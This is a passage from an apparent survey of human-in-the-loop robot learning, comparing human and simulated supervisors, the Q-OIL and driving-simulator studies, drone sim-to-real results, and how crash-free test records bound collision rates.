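Designers can add human weaknesses to a program, which can change the results a lot. In the lunar-lander experiments of Pronovost and colleagues, a delay of eight steps cut RLIF's landing rate from over 60% to 27%. The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. A program that misses 5% of dangers at random will probably catch the agent's next attempt at the same mistake. A person who is alert for 57 minutes and distracted for three may also miss 5%, but leaves the agent unprotected for those three minutes.

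Human overreaction is easier to simulate. The drone's simulated supervisor sometimes intervened, as a nervous person might, when the drone could have avoided the obstacle alone.

People also adapt to the agent, whereas the drone's gate was trained on data from people watching an imperfect policy and stayed fixed after the drone improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog whose moves the researchers had programmed in advance. Participants tended to reward a move if the dog had behaved badly before, and to punish the same move if it had behaved well.

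*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a similar problem with an AI assistant trained on simulated users. Real people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, which the simulated users were not designed to do. A supervisor who comes to trust a robot might watch it less closely, and a fixed gate would not reproduce this change.

### What people did in the Q-OIL study

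*Q-OIL* studied how real people intervene by analysing 24 training runs, one for each of its eight supervisors on each of three tasks. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in these runs. They usually took over after progress stalled, not after a single bad action.

The study scored each correction by dividing the time needed to finish the task afterwards by the time needed after the best available action, so a perfect score is 1. The corrections averaged 3.16, while demonstrations by people averaged 1.91. If the best action leaves the robot 20 steps from its goal, a correction with the average score leaves it about 63 steps away. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when it started.

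These scores measure progress toward the goal rather than safety, so they fall when someone pulls the arm away from the goal to avoid a collision. They are also estimates from a trained reference policy, which might undervalue a grasp it never learned.

The researchers used the data to build a more realistic gate. It takes the reference policy's value estimate for the current state and subtracts the estimate from $k$ steps earlier. If the difference is below a threshold $\delta$, the simulated supervisor intervenes with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$.

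The best fit used $k = 9$ steps and $\delta = -0.158$. Because $\delta$ is negative, a robot meets the condition only if its estimated value falls by more than 0.158 over nine steps. A robot that stands still doesn't meet it, so the fitted rule detects declines in estimated value better than a lack of progress.

On data not used for fitting, the new rule caught 61% of human interventions, but only 17.5% of its alarms matched one. A rule that judged only the current action caught 45%, and 11% of its alarms matched one. The new rule is better, but still a poor predictor of when a particular person will step in.

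The progress-based simulated supervisor was much better at predicting which learning methods would do well. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The order of the methods by final success was the same with this supervisor as with the people. Other simulated supervisors changed the order. HIL-SERL did better when interventions came at random. When they depended on the quality of the current action, HIL-SERL did worse and HG-DAgger did better.

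An exact match in the ranking of six methods would happen by chance only once in 720 tries. But the ranking covers only two tasks and measures success, not accidents. The data used to fit the rule also came from people supervising only HIL-SERL. The lengths of the simulated takeovers are unsuitable for measuring workload, because the program drew them from the shortest 75% of human takeovers.

When the simulated corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive. The differences between methods grew when the corrections were weaker, so tests with a perfect simulated supervisor may not show how much a method depends on good corrections.

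### The same methods under people and a program

Cai and colleagues compared seven methods in a driving simulator, once with human supervisors and once with a trained policy as the supervisor. The human supervisors were five students with driving licences and gaming experience. The table shows the results after 10,000 training steps. IWR and EIL are older methods for learning from interventions, and Ensemble-DAgger requests supervisor help when several copies of the policy disagree.

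| Method | Test success, people | Test success, program | Intervention rate, people | Intervention rate, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 81% | 29% | 18% |
| PVP | 46% | 56% | 49% | 25% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45% | 49% | 32% | 29% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 36% | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| IWR | 23% | 33% | 52% | 27% |
| HACO | 11% | 36% | 63% | 26% |
| EIL | 1% | 11% | 69% | 39% |

Only HACO and IWR swapped places in the ranking by success, but the intervention rates changed much more. For the five methods in which the supervisor decides when to step in, people were in control 1.6 to 2.4 times as often as the program. The difference was small for ThriftyDAgger and Ensemble-DAgger, in which the agent asks for help.

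The instructions explain some of the gap. Participants started with one or two fully manual drives and could also intervene to teach the car their own driving preferences. But participants in any human study need some instructions, and these affect the measured workload. In a real-robot study for *MILE*, people received no guidance on how often to intervene, and they intervened about 30% to 40% of the time.

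A program can thus be good enough for choosing between learning methods while seriously underestimating the human effort they need.

### From simulated worlds to hardware

The drone's simulator supplied exact positions and velocities. Wang and colleagues' real drone had to estimate them from its cameras and motion sensors, and its decisions could lag 0.4 seconds behind its camera images. In that time, the drone flies 8 centimetres at 0.2 metres per second but 80 centimetres at 2 metres per second, which could easily make it hit a pillar it would otherwise have passed. A simulator can include noise and delay, but only if the designers know roughly how large they are.

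Several recent studies have each tested their intervention method both in simulation and on hardware. *Q-OIL* trained a real robot arm on three tasks with one human supervisor. Its method reached success rates 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less intervention. *Q-OIL* also trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot completed the task in 50% of tests after 17 takeovers in training. With the best alternative method, it never completed the task, despite 36 takeovers.

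The advantage in learning speed carried over from simulation to real robots. The real-robot results are weaker evidence about harm, because the main measure was task success. For the single arm, the software also kept all movements inside a safe box, so many dangerous movements were impossible whatever the policy had learned.

The method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* also worked outside the simulator. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned a task from scratch in 15 minutes, under human supervision and without a reward. One of the tasks required the robot to stop if a person suddenly stepped in front of it.

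Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, combined PVP with an algorithm that predicts a range of possible returns. They tested the combined method in a driving simulator and on a real vehicle. They report that training was safe and needed little data in both settings.

The robots in these studies learned on real hardware. The results show that a learning method can work both in simulation and on hardware, but not that a collision rate measured in simulation predicts the real one. To test that, researchers would have to freeze one policy, run it without a supervisor in matching simulated and real scenes, and compare the collisions. With a heavy drone, the real-world runs may be too dangerous until the policy is very good.

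### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect test record leaves room for rare accidents. Suppose a policy crashes in a fraction $p$ of flights and the flights are independent. The probability of $n$ flights without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

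The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, rounded up. If the true crash rate were higher than $3/n$, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no crashes.

| Flights without a crash | Upper bound on the crash rate | Flying time at one minute per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 hours |

A single crash raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. With one crash in 3,000 flights, it is 0.16% instead of 0.1%.

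The full drone method had no collisions in 50 flights, which covered ten test scenes in each of its last five evaluations. The formula gives a bound of 6%, but the flights were not independent, because each scene appeared five times and a policy that can cross a scene once can probably cross it again. A rough correction divides the number of flights by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of flights per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between flights in the same scene. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 50 flights count as about 17 independent ones, and the bound rises to 16%. If repeated flights add no information ($\rho = 1$), the bound is 26%.

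The policy also continued to train between evaluations, so the 50 flights tested five slightly different versions of it. The comparison figures also have problems. Wang and colleagues tested the network that copied the supervisor in only one evaluation of ten flights, so its 40% collision rate means four crashes. Ordinary PPO's rate of 22.5% would be 11.25 crashes in 50 flights, so that average must come from a different number of flights.

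Comparing two safe policies takes even more data. If one crashes in 0.1% of flights and the other in 0.05%, a study needs about 47,000 flights with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That many flights are hard to collect outside a simulator.

However, running more simulated flights does not correct errors in the simulator. Suppose the real building has a glass door that the drone's depth camera can't detect, and one flight in 1,000 leads through it. In a simulator without glass doors, the drone could complete three million flights without a crash, which would give an upper bound of 0.0001% on the crash rate. The real crash rate would be at least 0.1%, a thousand times that bound.

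### Missing failures, chosen policies and single supervisors

The formula also assumes that the record is complete. Suppose a drone heads for a collision in 200 of its 1,000 training flights, and the supervisor prevents 190 of the collisions. If the researchers delete the ten flights that ended in a collision, the record shows 990 flights without one, although the true collision rate was 1%.

Wang and colleagues deleted episodes in which the supervisor failed to prevent a collision, so their statement that the agent never saw a collision in training is true only of the data it learned from. The agent also gets no penalty or correction for the dangers in those flights, so it may fly into the same dangers later.

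Policies selected for their high test scores may have scored well by chance. If 200 policies each crash in 10% of flights and each makes 20 test flights, the chance of no crashes is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, so about 24 of them will have a crash-free record despite being no safer than the rest. Tan and colleagues kept 200 policies after the first simulated colon and ten after the second, then tested the ten on a third. The new test removes this bias from the scores, but the results still describe the selected policies and not a typical training run.

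Using a single supervisor makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose the standard deviation of success rates is 10 percentage points between supervisors and 5 points between runs with the same supervisor. Ten runs with one supervisor give a standard error of $\sqrt{100 + 25/10} \approx 10$ points for the average supervisor's success rate. Two runs with each of five supervisors reduce it to $\sqrt{100/5 + 25/10} \approx 5$ points. If one person supervises every method, practice can also favour the methods tested last.

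Zhao and colleagues had one operator supervise all of their online training. They noticed that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well some methods learned, including HIL-SERL, so they had the operator follow a fixed procedure. After a serious deviation, the operator let the robot continue until the attempt timed out. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrated the whole task. This makes the comparison fairer, but the measured effort depends on the procedure as well as the method. The procedure also couldn't be used with a drone that is about to hit a wall, because waiting for the attempt to time out would let it crash.

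Larger human studies are possible, at least in simulation. *Colonoscopy Navigation using End-to-End Deep Visuomotor Control* (2022) compared a learned policy with 20 expert endoscopists in a virtual colon. In a second study, it had 20 novices supervise the learned policy and an older rule-based controller, and found the learned policy easier to supervise.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A paper that calls its method "safe" may be making any of four claims, and each requires different evidence.

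| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful events in training | A count of all harm, including deleted episodes, with and without the supervisor | A low total penalty |
| A safe policy without the supervisor | Many tests of a frozen policy in new scenes, with the supervisor removed | A training record without accidents |
| A lower human load | Attended time, takeovers and workload from several people | The intervention rate of a simulated supervisor |
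| Safety in the real world | Enough hardware tests under the conditions of actual use | Simulated collision counts, or task success on hardware |

In simulated driving, HACO had about 30 safety violations during training, compared with 24,000 for ordinary PPO. This supports the claim that interventions can make training safer, though only in simulation. The learned policy's safety without interventions needs a separate test, because one of the gates that Wagener and colleagues tried allowed no violations during training but produced policies that were unsafe once the gate was removed.

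The hardware experiments in *UniIntervene*, the predecessor of UniIntervene++, are more informative about human load than any simulated supervisor. Across five tasks with a real arm, the method cut the intervention rate by 57% compared with HIL-SERL, with each rate based on three training runs. This suggests that the method reduces the time people spend at the controls, but it doesn't show whether they spend less time watching.

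Real-world safety is the hardest claim to test because removing the supervisor may be too dangerous. It is safer to test a frozen policy under supervision and count both interventions and crashes. The real drone in Wang and colleagues' trial still needed human help at the end, so it was not yet ready to pass such a test.
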